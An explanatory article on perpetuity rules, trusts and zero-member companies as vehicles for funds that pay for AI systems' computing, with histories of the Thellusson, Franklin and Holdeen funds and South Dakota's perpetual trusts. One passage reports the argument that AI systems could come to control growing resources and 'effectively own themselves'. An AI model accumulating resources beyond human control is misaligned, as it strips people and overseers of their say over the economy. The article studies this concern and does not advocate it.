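# Perpetual Trusts, Zero-Member Companies and Perpetuity Limits on AI-Held Resources

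## How property can be held without a living owner, and the legal limits on time

Perpetuity limits are rules of property law that restrict how far into the future a person can tie up wealth. English courts developed the best known, the rule against perpetuities, at the end of the seventeenth century to limit how much control one generation of a family could keep over the property of later ones. For most of their history the limits concerned dead people and their descendants, but they now also matter for AI systems, because a fund can pay for a system's computing, or be managed on its instructions, long after everyone who set it up has died. The system cannot own the fund, so something else must, and the choice of legal vehicle determines which time limits, if any, apply.

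### Who can own things

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue. Nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds: natural persons, who have the status because they are human, and juridical persons, such as companies, which have it because a state granted it (Chesterman 2026, *From Slaves to Synths?*). Temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also juridical persons, so the status is not limited to businesses or groups of people.

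Software cannot hold property today because no legislature has made it a legal person. Courts have addressed the question mostly in intellectual property cases brought by Stephen Thaler. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected his patent applications naming his AI machine DABUS as the inventor, and Insurance Journal (2023) quotes the judges' remark that "DABUS is not a person at all". In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit rejected his application for US copyright in a work that listed another of his machines as its sole author. One of the court's reasons was that the Copyright Act ties ownership to the author's capacity to hold property, which a machine lacks. The law firm Finnegan points out that the judges did not treat this provision, or any other, as decisive by itself. They took the incapacity of machines as a premise for interpreting a copyright statute,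 and were not asked for a general ruling on property.

Software can still trade, but under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws, the contracts it makes bind the person who uses it. A trading bot that buys shares therefore buys them for its operator. A program may have the only password to an account, but that control does not give it legal title to the assets in the account.

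People disagree about whether this should change. Chesterman thinks most states could give AI systems legal personality but none has to, and for now none should, because developers could then hide behind a "person" with no assets. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports the opposing argument, from the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, that letting advanced systems own property and make contracts could be useful. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, finds that a growing number of organisations and politicians take that side.

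### Companies and trusts

Until the law changes, anyone who wants a fund to serve an AI system has to find another owner for the money. The two standard options are a company and a trust, which work quite differently.

A company is a legal person, so it owns its bank account, buildings and patents itself. Its shareholders own shares in the company but have no title to its assets, so the company still owns those assets when the shareholders die or sell their shares.

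A trust is a relationship in which one person, the trustee, holds property and must use it for somebody else, the beneficiary, or for a stated purpose. The settlor creates the trust and puts the property in. If a grandmother transfers £10,000 to her solicitor to invest for her grandson, the solicitor owns the money. The account is in the solicitor's name, and only she can sign for it. But she owes the grandson a duty to use the money for him, and he can sue her if she does not.

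The trustee owns the assets in a common law trust, although people, including tax offices, often talk as if the trust did. Hofri-Winogradow (2026), in *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?*, finds that common law trusts remain relationships in which the trustee holds the assets, so each change of trustee carries a cost. He proposes making trusts legal persons, partly to save that cost. Swadling, in *Trusts and Ownership*, argues that the trustee's rights stay whole, and rejects as false the common description of a trust as ownership divided between trustee and beneficiary. He was writing about the Czech Civil Code, whose new form of trust leaves the property without an owner. The law can therefore create a fund that nobody owns, but an ordinary common law trust always has a trustee. The trustee must be a legal person, which can be a human being, a bank or a trust company.

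### Why somebody must be able to sue

The traditional rule for private trusts, the beneficiary principle, requires identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce the trust. The classic authority is *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, which was decided in 1804 and upheld on appeal in 1805. Ann Cracherode had left some £30,000 for the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of, and her cousins challenged the will. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that the words covered more than charity, and the money passed to her next of kin. The gift failed partly because its words were vague and partly because nobody could enforce it. "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance", Grant said. *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On* (Morris, 2020) treats this passage as the root of the principle. If nobody can take the bishop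 to court, he can do as he pleases with the money, which makes him its owner. Charitable trusts don't need identifiable beneficiaries because a public official, in England the Attorney General, can sue on the public's behalf.

The Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* define a beneficiary as a legal person, meaning an individual or a corporation. An AI system is neither, so a trust "for the upkeep of this model" has no beneficiary. It is a purpose trust, in the same class as a trust for a grave or a pet.

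English courts have upheld a few of these trusts. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842) the court upheld a gift of £50 a year for the upkeep of a dead man's favourite black mare, because the heir to the leftover money could sue if the trustee misbehaved. Morris repeats the good objection that the heir gains when less is spent on the mare. He might well sue a trustee who pockets the money, but he has no reason to sue one who underfeeds the horse. In 1960 the Court of Appeal called such trusts "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant" and refused to extend them.

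The legal scholar David Hayton has proposed that the settlor appoint an enforcer, a person with no interest in the property whose job is to hold the trustee to the terms. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands have put the idea into statute, and statutes elsewhere allow purpose trusts on various conditions. Morris objects that an enforcer might neglect the job or join the trustee in stealing the fund, so the settlor would need a second enforcer to watch the first. Morris also argues that if the enforcer is more reliable than the trustee, the settlor should make the enforcer the trustee instead. Neither objection is fatal, since beneficiaries can also be careless, or too young to know that they have rights. But a beneficiary who loses money at least has a motive to sue, while an enforcer has only a sense of duty or a fee. If the trustee fails to provide for an AI system's upkeep, the system has no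 standing to sue.

### The rule against perpetuities

The three time limits are separate from the question of enforcement. Even judges do not always distinguish between them. Morris shows that the High Court, in a 1969 case about a company sports ground, never made clear which limit it was applying.

The rule against perpetuities applies to future interests, which are rights to property that someone may get later if a condition is met. An interest vests once its conditions are met and the person who takes it exists and can be identified. Under the standard formula, which the American law professor John Chipman Gray gave in 1886, a future interest is valid only if it must vest, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of some person alive when it was created. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities*, an article on Ontario law, still starts from this formula.

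Lawyers call that person a life in being. A settlor may name the lives, and some wills name every descendant of Queen Victoria alive at the testator's death, which can extend the period past a century. One testator tried to name everybody alive in the world, and the court refused to allow it. Courts have also required the lives to be human, which rules out corporations, animals and plants and makes it doubtful at best that software could qualify. If there is no life in being, the period is 21 years.

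The Ministry of Justice illustrates the rule with two gifts, to which dates are added here. In the first, X dies in 2026 and leaves money to the first of A's children to reach 21. A is alive and has no children yet. She has a daughter in 2030 and dies in 2031. The daughter turns 21 in 2051, and the perpetuity period ends in 2052, 21 years after A's death. The gift satisfies the rule whatever the dates, because A cannot have children after her death, so any child of hers who reaches 21 must do so within 21 years of it.

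If X instead leaves the money to the first of A's children to become a doctor, the daughter might qualify in 2056, aged 26, four years after the period has run out. At common law, that possibility alone made the gift void on the day X died, even though A might live to ninety and see her daughter qualify within the period.

Modern statutes have removed most of this harshness, chiefly through a principle called wait and see, under which a gift stands until it becomes clear that it will not vest in time. England adopted the principle in 1964. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* replaced the old period with a single one of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales. The usual model in the United States is the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities of 1986, under which an interest is valid if it passes the old test at the outset, or if it actually vests or ends within 90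 years. Around thirty US jurisdictions have adopted some version, while others, including South Dakota, have repealed the rule against perpetuities altogether. In the example above, the daughter who qualifies in 2056 would take the money under either statute. If no child of A had become a doctor, the gift could have stayed open until 2116 under the American rule and 2151 under the English one.

The rule does not limit how long an owner may hold property. If X leaves money to A outright, A's interest vests at once and the rule no longer applies. If A is a company, it may keep the money for as long as it exists. The holder of a future interest may even receive the property after the period ends, as long as the taker's identity is certain within it. The rule is aimed at unresolved conditions, which keep property off the market because a buyer will pay little for land that may pass to a stranger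 if some condition is met in sixty years. An owner whose title is settled does not create this problem by declining to sell.

In practice, the rule against perpetuities brings most English private trusts to an end. Once all the interests have vested in adults of sound mind, those adults can together demand the property and close the trust, under a power that dates from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). American courts allow this less freely. In both countries the power depends on there being beneficiaries, and a purpose trust has none.

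### The duration rule

A purpose trust has no beneficiary in whom an interest could vest, so a rule about vesting does little to limit it. The common law therefore limits how long the trust itself can last. The duration rule requires a purpose trust to end within a life in being plus 21 years, or within 21 years if the settlor names no life. In England, a gift of £5,000 in a will to keep a family grave tidy is valid if it is limited to 21 years but invalid if it is to last "for ever".

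Courts have sometimes been lenient with testators here. In *Re Hooper* (1932) the will told the trustees to look after some graves for as long as they legally could, and the judge read that as 21 years. *Re Dean* (1889) upheld a trust for horses and hounds that could run for 50 years. The judge warned that such trusts must keep within the perpetuity period but never said how this one did. In *Re Haines* (1952) the judge let a trust for a cat run for the cat's lifetime because cats usually live about 16 years. Morris regards both animal decisions as mistakes, and later courts have been stricter.

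The 2009 Act expressly does not change the duration rule, so a purpose trust in England cannot use the 125-year period. A settlor who wants a trust to last longer than a lifetime and 21 years needs a jurisdiction whose statute allows it.

### The accumulation rule

Accumulating income means adding it to a trust's capital instead of paying it out. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a woman who puts £10,000 in trust for her ten-year-old grandson and tells the trustees to reinvest the income until she dies, so that he will have a larger sum to buy a house with. At 5 per cent a year, £10,000 grows to about £27,900 in 21 years and about £1.3 million in 100 years.

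An accumulation rule stops the reinvestment of income after a set period. With a limit of 21 years, the fund in this example would remain in trust at about £27,900, and the trustees would pay out the income, roughly £1,400 a year, to whoever would have received it without the instruction to reinvest.

Parliament, not the courts, created the limit on accumulating trust income, after an outcry over a will in the 1790s. Later English law let settlors choose from six periods, such as the settlor's life or the 21 years after the settlor's death. The 2009 Act abolished the limit for private trusts but kept a cap for charities, normally 21 years. According to the Ministry of Justice, private trustees still cannot accumulate income for ever, because the rule against perpetuities in effect limits the life of the trust. Where a legislature has also repealed that rule, this restriction no longer applies.

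### Why companies fall outside all three

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gives every corporation perpetual existence unless its founding certificate sets an end date. It does the same for LLCs, a more flexible type of company whose internal rules are set mostly by contract. Other jurisdictions have similar statutes. A company can therefore own a building for 500 years without violating any perpetuity limit.

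Companies can hold property indefinitely without a special exemption. A company owns its assets outright, so its interest has vested and the rule against perpetuities is satisfied from the start. The duration rule does not apply to it because it is not a trust, whatever purpose its founders had in mind. It also owns its profits, and reinvesting them indefinitely does not count as "accumulation" in trust law. The old English accumulation rule did not cover even trusts that companies set up. The rule against perpetuities did once affect companies in limited cases, such as when they granted an option to buy land at a distant date, but the 2009 Act removed options from the rule in England and Wales. The limits still apply when a company acts as trustee, because they then depend on the terms of the trust.

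The law could probably leave companies free of time limits because people controlled them. Shareholders can vote out the directors, demand dividends or wind the company up, and Chesterman also stresses that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. A company without shareholders would still have perpetual life and the freedom to reinvest.

Some writers worry about large AI-controlled holdings for reasons that go beyond any single fund. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve people largely because they depend on people. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending, which depends mainly on what people earn, makes up around 70 per cent. If AI systems replace human labour, workers lose that income, and the systems may control a growing share of resources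 and of the decisions about them. The paper adds that some systems may "effectively own themselves". People could stay well off and still lose their say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out conflict and organised opposition. The accumulation rule slightly supports his objection, since Parliament passed it amid fears that endlessly compounding private fortunes might threaten the power of the Crown, though it repealed most of the rule two centuries later.

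How far a particular vehicle could contribute to such a process depends on which of the trustee, beneficiary, director and owner, if any, must be human, how long the arrangement can last, and whether it may accumulate income without limit or must at some point pay it out. It also depends on who can go to court to stop the arrangement and has enough at stake to do so.

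## Funds left to compound: Thellusson, Franklin and Holdeen

People set money aside to grow for generations long before anyone thought of doing so for a machine, and three cases are well documented. Peter Thellusson's fund ran for 59 years and Benjamin Franklin's for 200, while Jonathan Holdeen intended some of his to run for 1,000. All three men used trusts and intended the money for human or public recipients.

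A fund that reinvests everything it earns grows according to the compound growth formula:

F = P × (1 + r)^t

P is the starting sum, r the yearly return after costs, t the number of years and F the final sum. At 5 per cent a year, money doubles about every 14 years. Over long periods, a small change in r makes a large difference to F. £1,000 left for 200 years becomes £17.3 million at 5 per cent, £2.6 million at 4 per cent and about £370,000 at 3 per cent. Fees that reduce the return from 5 to 4 per cent therefore cut the fund's final value by about 85 per cent.

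### Thellusson's will

Thellusson, a London merchant banker, died in 1797 worth about £800,000. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), he gave his widow more than £2,000 a year and his six children legacies of several thousand pounds each, and left the remaining £600,000 or so in trust. That was more than the £500,000 the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790. The trustees were to spend all the income on more land until his sons and any grandsons born or conceived in his lifetime, who turned out to number nine in total, had all died. The fund would then be split into three equal parts, one for the eldest male descendant of each son, and nobody alive at Thellusson's death could receive any of it.

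Thellusson's family, who would inherit the money if the trust failed, went to court nine months after he died. The lowest estimate put to the judges was that the fund would exceed £19 million if the last survivor lived another seventy years and the money earned 5 per cent a year. At that rate, £600,000 would compound to £18.3 million over seventy years, so the estimate was about right.

In *Thellusson v Woodford* (1799) the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will unkind and illiberal but upheld it. Thellusson had kept within the rule against perpetuities, because the trust would last only for the lives of people alive or conceived when he died. No separate rule limited accumulation. The House of Lords dismissed the family's appeal in 1805. Lord Eldon said that a testator who may lawfully delay the vesting of a fund may also let its income accumulate until then.

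Within months of his own judgment, and without waiting for the appeal, Loughborough brought in a bill to prevent more wills like Thellusson's. He told the Lords that several conveyancers already had instructions to draw up similar ones. The peers' motives were partly political. Land brought power, seats in the unreformed House of Commons were for sale, and Thellusson's eldest son had bought one in 1795. Lord Hawkesbury warned that too much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act 1800.

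The Act allowed a settlor to choose one of four periods for accumulation: the settlor's life, 21 years from the settlor's death, or the childhood of either of two classes of people. Thellusson's fund would have stopped growing at about £1.7 million under the 21-year option, even if it earned 5 per cent a year. But the Act did not apply to wills already in force, so his trustees could keep accumulating the income.

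By the time the last of the nine died in 1856, the fund should have grown to about £10.7 million at 5 per cent. In 1859 it held little more than half a million, less than Thellusson had put in. Decades of litigation had produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. At that time the Court of Chancery would not settle even one doubtful point about a trust without taking over the administration of the whole estate. Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, remarked in 1831 that the court had provided very well against the accumulation that had once alarmed everybody. He put the estate's income at nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died and little more than £22,000 a generation later.

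Brougham's figures also suggest that 5 per cent was always too optimistic. An income of £20,000 on £600,000 is a return of 3.3 per cent, which would have produced about £4.2 million by 1856. The £150,000 in legal costs explains only a small part of the remaining gap. If it was paid in equal yearly amounts, keeping that money invested at 3.3 per cent would have added about £450,000. The rest of the gap probably came from income that the trustees and the court never reinvested, or from land that lost value.

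### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to the two cities. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960) quotes his terms. Each city was to lend the money at 5 per cent to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship, in loans of £15 to £60. After 100 years he expected each fund to hold £131,000, which is what the formula gives. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out £31,000 for a second century. He expected this sum to grow to £4,061,000, of which the city would get about a quarter and the state the rest.

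| | Franklin's forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about 100 years | £131,000 (about $582,000) | $431,396 | about $100,000 |
| Average yearly growth so far | 5% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 (about $18 million) | about $4.5 million | about $2 million |

The dollar forecasts use the exchange rate at which Boston received its £1,000, and the growth rates are calculated from the sums. Boston's first figure comes from the court and dates from January 1894. Philadelphia's comes from *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps on Giving* (Schwartz, 2009), and Billy Penn (2023) gives the same totals for 1990. The lower figure of $520,000 for Philadelphia in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) matches the city's quarter of the $2 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, by the historian Bruce Yenawine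 (1995), compares the two funds' combined $6.5 million with the $36 million Franklin had expected.

The loan scheme broke down in both cities. Boston lent out nearly all its money in the first few years, but qualified applicants then became scarce. Apprenticeships were dying out, and young men struggled to find two citizens willing to guarantee the debt. By 1836 less than 6 per cent of the fund was on loan, and Boston made its last loan in 1886.

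Boston probably owes most of its lead to how it invested the idle money. From 1827 its managers kept most of the fund with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, where it earned a steady return. Philadelphia was slower to find another use for its idle money. Carosa (2017), in *Ben Franklin Trusts*, traces part of its shortfall to money that nobody borrowed, and quotes an 1885 resolution that put $3,000 into mortgages or loans. Schwartz adds that officials took large sums from the bequests, to cover public debt in Philadelphia and to pay for favoured building projects in Boston. The gap opened in the first century. Boston's fund was about four times the size of Philadelphia's in the early 1890s but little more than twice its size in 1990. Boston had done better by departing from Franklin's instructions, since a manager who lent only to married apprentices would have had almost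 no borrowers.

In the second century Boston's return was lower. The city paid out $329,300 in 1894 and kept about $102,000, which grew by about 4 per cent a year until 1990. At 5 per cent it would have reached $11 million. Much of the growth was inflation. By Schwartz's conversion, prices rose about 23-fold between 1890 and 2008. Cautious investment may also have lowered Boston's return considerably. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, reports that the fund grew by 75 per cent in the 1950s, while the Schoellkopf Fund, a private fund with no politicians involved and few limits on its investments, grew by 285 per cent. But this comparison covers only one decade and one other fund.

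People also went to court to get the money. In 1890 Franklin's descendants sued in both cities, claiming that the gifts were void and the money belonged to them. In the Pennsylvania case, *Franklin's Estate*, Heydrick was willing to assume for the sake of argument that the accumulation was illegal, but the heirs still lost. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature agreed to end Boston's trust early and give the money to a technical school, if the state's highest court approved. The body that asked for approval ran the school, and its members also managed the fund. The court refused because Franklin had wanted to make not only loans to tradesmen but also large gifts to later generations, and the gifts were still possible. In 1993 it ruled against the school again and awarded nearly $5 million to the city and the state (Nealon 1993).

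### Holdeen's trusts

Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted to replace taxation with the income from a government-owned fund large enough to pay for everything the government did. Between 1945 and 1955 he created five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, with terms of 500 to 1,000 years and his daughter and son as trustees. According to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's judgment in *Trust of Holdeen* (Roberts, 1979), he chose Pennsylvania because he hoped its courts would be more sympathetic than New York's.

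Holdeen's trusts reinvested only part of their income. In the first of the five, Trust 45-10, the share of income paid out rose by one five-hundredth each year. The Unitarian Universalist Association, a church body, would get a fifth of the income after 100 years and half after 250. In 2444 the whole fund would go to the state. Over its 500-year life, the trust would reinvest an average of about half its income, so it would grow roughly as much as a fund that reinvested everything for 250 years. At 5 per cent, a dollar in Trust 45-10 would become a little over $200,000 by the end, compared with $39 billion if the trustees reinvested all the income.

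By one estimate, the fund held more than $12 million when the dispute came before the courts in the 1970s. If all of it had been in Trust 45-10 and had kept earning 5 per cent, it would have grown to about $550 billion by 2444. On a similar scale stretched over 1,000 years, the figure would exceed $100 quadrillion. Two economic experts told a Pennsylvania court in 1977 that the trusts would end up owning the world and employing everyone in it, according to an article quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Let Us Give To Future*. The arithmetic supports this claim for the thousand-year trusts if returns stay at 5 per cent however large the fund becomes, but not for the 500-year ones, particularly as $550 billion would probably buy far less in 2444 than it does now.

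The federal tax authority had challenged the trusts while Holdeen was alive. In a dispute over his 1945 income, it argued that the gifts were void from the outset because the funds were to accumulate for so long, as the appeal judge Moore recorded in 1959. A district court then found the accumulation in Trust 45-10 unlawful, but the appeal court reversed that finding, according to *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner*.

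The church's challenge succeeded after the tax authority's had failed. Mises Wire reports that church officials accepted the arrangement during Holdeen's lifetime, then claimed all the income after he died in 1967. They had a helpful precedent from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964), in a case about a man who wanted income to accumulate for a Masonic lodge for 400 years. The lodge asked for the money sooner, and the state's Attorney General supported it. The judges held that even a charitable trust may accumulate income only for as long as is reasonable given its purposes and circumstances, and that 400 years was too long.

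Holdeen's periods clearly failed that test, and in 1979 the court declared his directions to accumulate void from the day he made them. The trusts survived but had to pay out their income every year. The income already accumulated went to the church, because Holdeen had foreseen this risk and named the church to receive any income the trustees could not legally accumulate.

By then nobody was defending the full 500 or 1,000 years. The state was due to receive the whole fund eventually, but it argued only about who should get the income built up so far. Holdeen's children, who were trustees, accepted that the full terms were too long and asked the court to shorten them. The court refused to hear their appeal because trustees have no standing to appeal merely to keep a trust going.

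### Whether law or losses kept the funds small

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that many people would gladly give to the distant future, but that legislatures and judges stop them for fear that such funds will come to dominate the economy. He thinks the funds would do good by raising the share of world income that people save, and that after an initial dip there would be more to consume. As the funds grew very large, interest rates would fall, which would encourage everyone to take a longer view. He adds that investment returns have historically exceeded economic growth.

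Holdeen's case fits this argument best. His money was growing, and a court stopped the accumulation because of how long he wanted it to last. But the trusts were only a few decades old, so their record offers little guidance on how they would have fared over centuries. Thellusson's case fits partly. The 1800 Act probably prevented more wills like his, but no rule stopped his own fund from accumulating, and it ended up smaller than it began.

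Franklin's funds are hard to reconcile with Hanson's view. Judges protected them from Franklin's heirs, and later from a legislature and the managers. Even with this protection, the two funds together reached only 18 per cent of his forecast. Small charitable funds can also do well without any change in the law. In an example from the article Hanson quotes, Anna Mott, a campaigner for women's votes, left $1,000 to grow for 100 years. It paid the city of Toledo $215,000 in 2002, a return of about 5.5 per cent a year.

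Hanson could reply that poor returns only delay the result. A fund earning 4 per cent still doubles every 18 years, and over 500 years it turns one dollar into more than $300 million. But the fund has to survive that long. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by a lawsuit, theft, war or bad investment, its chance of lasting 200 years is about 13 per cent, and its chance of lasting 500 is less than 1 per cent. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a comment in an online discussion of long-lived charities, attributes the failures to a combination of courts that refuse to enforce a dead donor's wishes, upheavals in property rights, and ordinary economic turnover that makes old investments worthless. That combination fits these three funds better than the law alone does.

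Some of the losses occurred without anyone trying to harm the funds. Franklin's funds did worse because apprenticeships died out, the managers settled for modest returns and prices rose. A fund that supports an AI system would face the same risks, although a capable manager, human or software, might handle them better than Boston's aldermen did.

Other losses happened because particular people stood to gain. Thellusson's children and Franklin's descendants sued because they would inherit if the trust failed. The church and the Masonic lodge wanted income that was otherwise going back into the fund. City officials had public debts to pay and projects to build. A fund for an AI system may have fewer such people seeking its money. If a company sets it up, there are no disinherited children, and if all the money is for computing, there is no church or other beneficiary to seek a larger share.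 The tax authority would still have a reason to challenge the fund's terms, as it did when it taxed Holdeen on his trusts' income and he sued for a refund. But its aim would be to collect tax, and a fund that pays its taxes can keep growing.

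## South Dakota and the repeal of the rule against perpetuities

South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983, four years after Pennsylvania's highest court stopped Holdeen's trusts from accumulating income. The provision reads in full, "The common-law rule against perpetuities is not in force in this state." A private trust there can last forever, as long as the trustee or someone else has the power to sell its property. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed perpetual trusts or something close to them.

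South Dakota seems to have repealed the rule to help a mining company rather than to attract trust business. Kraning (2025), in *Trust the Process*, traces the repeal to the Homestake Mining Company, which had mined gold in the Black Hills since 1876 and apparently wanted to be sure it could operate for more than a hundred years. He relies on local press reports because much of the legislative record is lost. This explanation is a little odd, because a company could already own a mine indefinitely under the old rule, although the rule could have invalidated options and other future rights over land.

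At first the repeal made almost no difference. Between 1983 and 1986 the average trust in South Dakota was only slightly larger than the average in North Dakota or Iowa. Idaho and Wisconsin had also dropped the rule by then, and hardly anyone seems to have created a perpetual trust in South Dakota, Idaho or Wisconsin.

### The tax that made perpetual trusts valuable

The demand came from a change in federal tax law, as *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) explains. Since 1916 the federal estate tax has applied to property that passes from a dead person to somebody else, apart from gifts to spouses and charities. A life interest, meaning a right to a trust's income for life, ends when its holder dies, so there is nothing to tax.

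For seventy years lawyers used this gap. A woman could leave money in a trust that paid income to her daughter for life, then to the daughter's children for their lives, and then passed the capital to the daughter's grandchildren. The family paid estate tax when the woman died and not again until those grandchildren died, perhaps more than a century later.

In 1986 Congress imposed the generation-skipping transfer tax, which is due each time a trust passes down a generation, at the highest estate tax rate. Congress also gave every person an exemption, which was $1 million at first and had reached $12.92 million by 2023. Money placed in a trust under the exemption, along with everything it earns, stays free of both the generation-skipping tax and the estate tax for as long as the trust lasts. Congress set no limit on how long a trust could last. Dukeminier and Krier think it probably assumed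 that most states would keep some version of the rule against perpetuities.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005) quotes a Delaware trust handbook's estimate of the tax saving. If $1 million grows by 5 per cent a year for a century, an exempt trust ends up with $131.5 million. If the family pays tax at 47 per cent, the top rate in 2005, every 25 years, it ends up with $10.4 million. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt the handbook's assumptions, and the history of Thellusson's and Franklin's funds gives good reason to doubt the 5 per cent return. But the exempt trust ends up nearly thirteen times as large whatever the return, because four payments of 47 per cent leave about 8 per cent of the money.

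Under the old rule, a careful lawyer could already keep a trust going for about a century, so a family needed a perpetual trust only to keep this saving for longer. If the settlor has a living grandchild, the first descendants who gain from abolition are the settlor's great-great-grandchildren. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out that these descendants share about 6 per cent of the settlor's genes, and that this was a reason to doubt whether many people would move their money to get a longer trust.

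### How the other states followed

Trust companies had a more immediate interest in repeal. A New Yorker who wants South Dakota law to govern a trust usually names a trustee there, gives it custody of the money, and writes the choice of law into the trust document. The South Dakota trustee then earns fees every year the trust lasts.

South Dakota already had banks that could take the business. Citibank had moved its credit card operation there in 1981, after the state removed its cap on interest rates. In the 1990s Citibank set up a trust company in the state and hired Pierce McDowell, who had published an article on the advantages of South Dakota trusts. According to Kraning, McDowell and his colleague Al King averaged 125 speeches a year on the subject between 1995 and 2001.

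Delaware was the first state to respond to the tax. In 1995 it abolished the rule for personal property held in trust, which means everything except land. According to the bill's official summary, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had "a competitive advantage over Delaware" in attracting trust assets. Eight more states acted between 1997 and 2000. New Jersey's bill was openly intended to let local banks offer dynasty trusts, which are family trusts designed to last for many generations or for ever, because banks in other states were already selling them. This was charter competition, in which jurisdictions try to attract trusts or companies by offering permissive law.

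Some legislatures preferred a very long limit to none. Florida's bankers wanted complete repeal, and there was talk of thousand-year "Millennial Trusts", but in 2001 the state settled on 360 years. Adam Hirsch, a law professor there, told Dukeminier he had heard that legislators got the number by multiplying the uniform act's 90 years by four. He thought the story might be apocryphal but was certain that the number was arbitrary.

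Dukeminier and Krier found no sign that legislators had turned against the rule's main purpose, which was to limit the control of the dead over the living. Three states allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but people seldom created them, which suggests that their later popularity came from the tax rather than from a wish to control distant descendants. But Dukeminier and Krier also allow that the rule may have been out of date for years without being troublesome enough for anyone to organise against it, until the tax gave wealthy families, their lawyers and their banks a reason to do so.

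### How much money moved

Settlors do not have to register private trusts, so most scholars assumed that nobody could measure the market for perpetual ones. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found a partial solution in the annual reports that banks and trust companies acting as trustees file with federal banking authorities. From these reports, they compiled annual figures for each state's total trust assets and number of accounts.

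They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in trust assets after a state abolished the rule and subtracts the change over the same period in states that kept it. If a rising stock market lifts trust assets everywhere, the subtraction removes that effect. The researchers also adjusted for economic conditions and for other changes in state law, such as statutes that let people shield their own money from creditors by putting it in trust.

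By 2003, abolition had raised a state's reported trust assets by an average of about $6 billion, or 20 per cent, and its average account size by about $200,000. The average state then had about $19 billion in trust assets and an average account of about $1 million. Seventeen states had abolished the rule during the period, which gives the study's best-known figure: roughly $100 billion (17 times $6 billion) had moved to take advantage of abolition, about a tenth of all reported trust money.

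The study is stronger evidence that abolition attracted money than it is of the amount, since the $100 billion figure is a point estimate with a margin of error. The data leave out trustees who do not report to federal authorities, such as a relative who manages a family trust. They are also state totals, so they do not show the terms of any trust, which accounts were perpetual or where the money came from.

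The method may also count some money twice. When a trust goes to Delaware instead of New York, Delaware's total rises and New York's falls, so the gap between them widens by twice the value of the trust. If all the gains came evenly from states that had kept the rule, the amount that moved would be about two-thirds of the estimate, which is still a large sum.

Abolishing the rule brought no visible increase in trust business to states that taxed the income of trusts from out of state. Settlors who go to another state to avoid federal tax presumably do not want to pay a new state tax there. The successful states therefore collected no income tax on the trusts they attracted. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach conclude that local bankers and lawyers, who earn the fees, drive the competition. Their companion study, *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (2006), found that abolishing the rule did not increase a state's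 trust business before the 1986 tax. Only three states had abolished it by then, so the test is weak, but the result agrees with what Dukeminier and Krier learned from practitioners.

South Dakota's trust companies have since come to hold far more than the 2005 estimate. Kraning reports that their total holdings, as reported to the state's Division of Banking, rose from $104 billion in 2011 to $607 billion in 2021, or about $685,000 per resident. The total excludes the trust departments of banks, including national banks with large operations in the state, so the true figure is probably higher. South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) lists 114 trust companies, 69 that serve the public and 45 that are private. One of them, the South Dakota Trust Company, which McDowell and King founded, reports $165 billion in assets under management, according to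 *South Dakota trust industry pioneers endow chair at USD Knudson School* (Ellis, 2026).

The 1983 repeal explains at most part of this growth. More than half of the growth between 2011 and 2021 came after 2018, when many other states also allowed perpetual trusts. Kraning gives more weight to South Dakota's lack of an income tax, its strict secrecy and the control it allows settlors. The state has also attracted foreign money because the United States has not joined the international system under which more than a hundred countries exchange information about each other's taxpayers.

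The state also works to keep its lead. A task force of trust professionals and officials has proposed changes to the law since 1997. The latest bill took effect in July 2026. Afdahl (2026), in *New Trust Legislation*, describes it as an effort to keep South Dakota's trust law "up to date and leading the nation".

### The range of limits, and the constitutional objection

The American limits on private trusts now run from the traditional period to no limit at all.

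| State | How long a private trust may last |
|---|---|
| South Dakota | No limit |
| Delaware | No limit for personal property, 110 years for land |
| Wyoming | 1,000 years, except for land |
| Arizona | 500 years, or no limit if the trust meets certain conditions |
| Nevada | 365 years |
| Michigan | 360 years for personal property |
| Washington | 150 years |
| California | 90 years, or lives in being plus 21 years |
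| New York | Lives in being plus 21 years |

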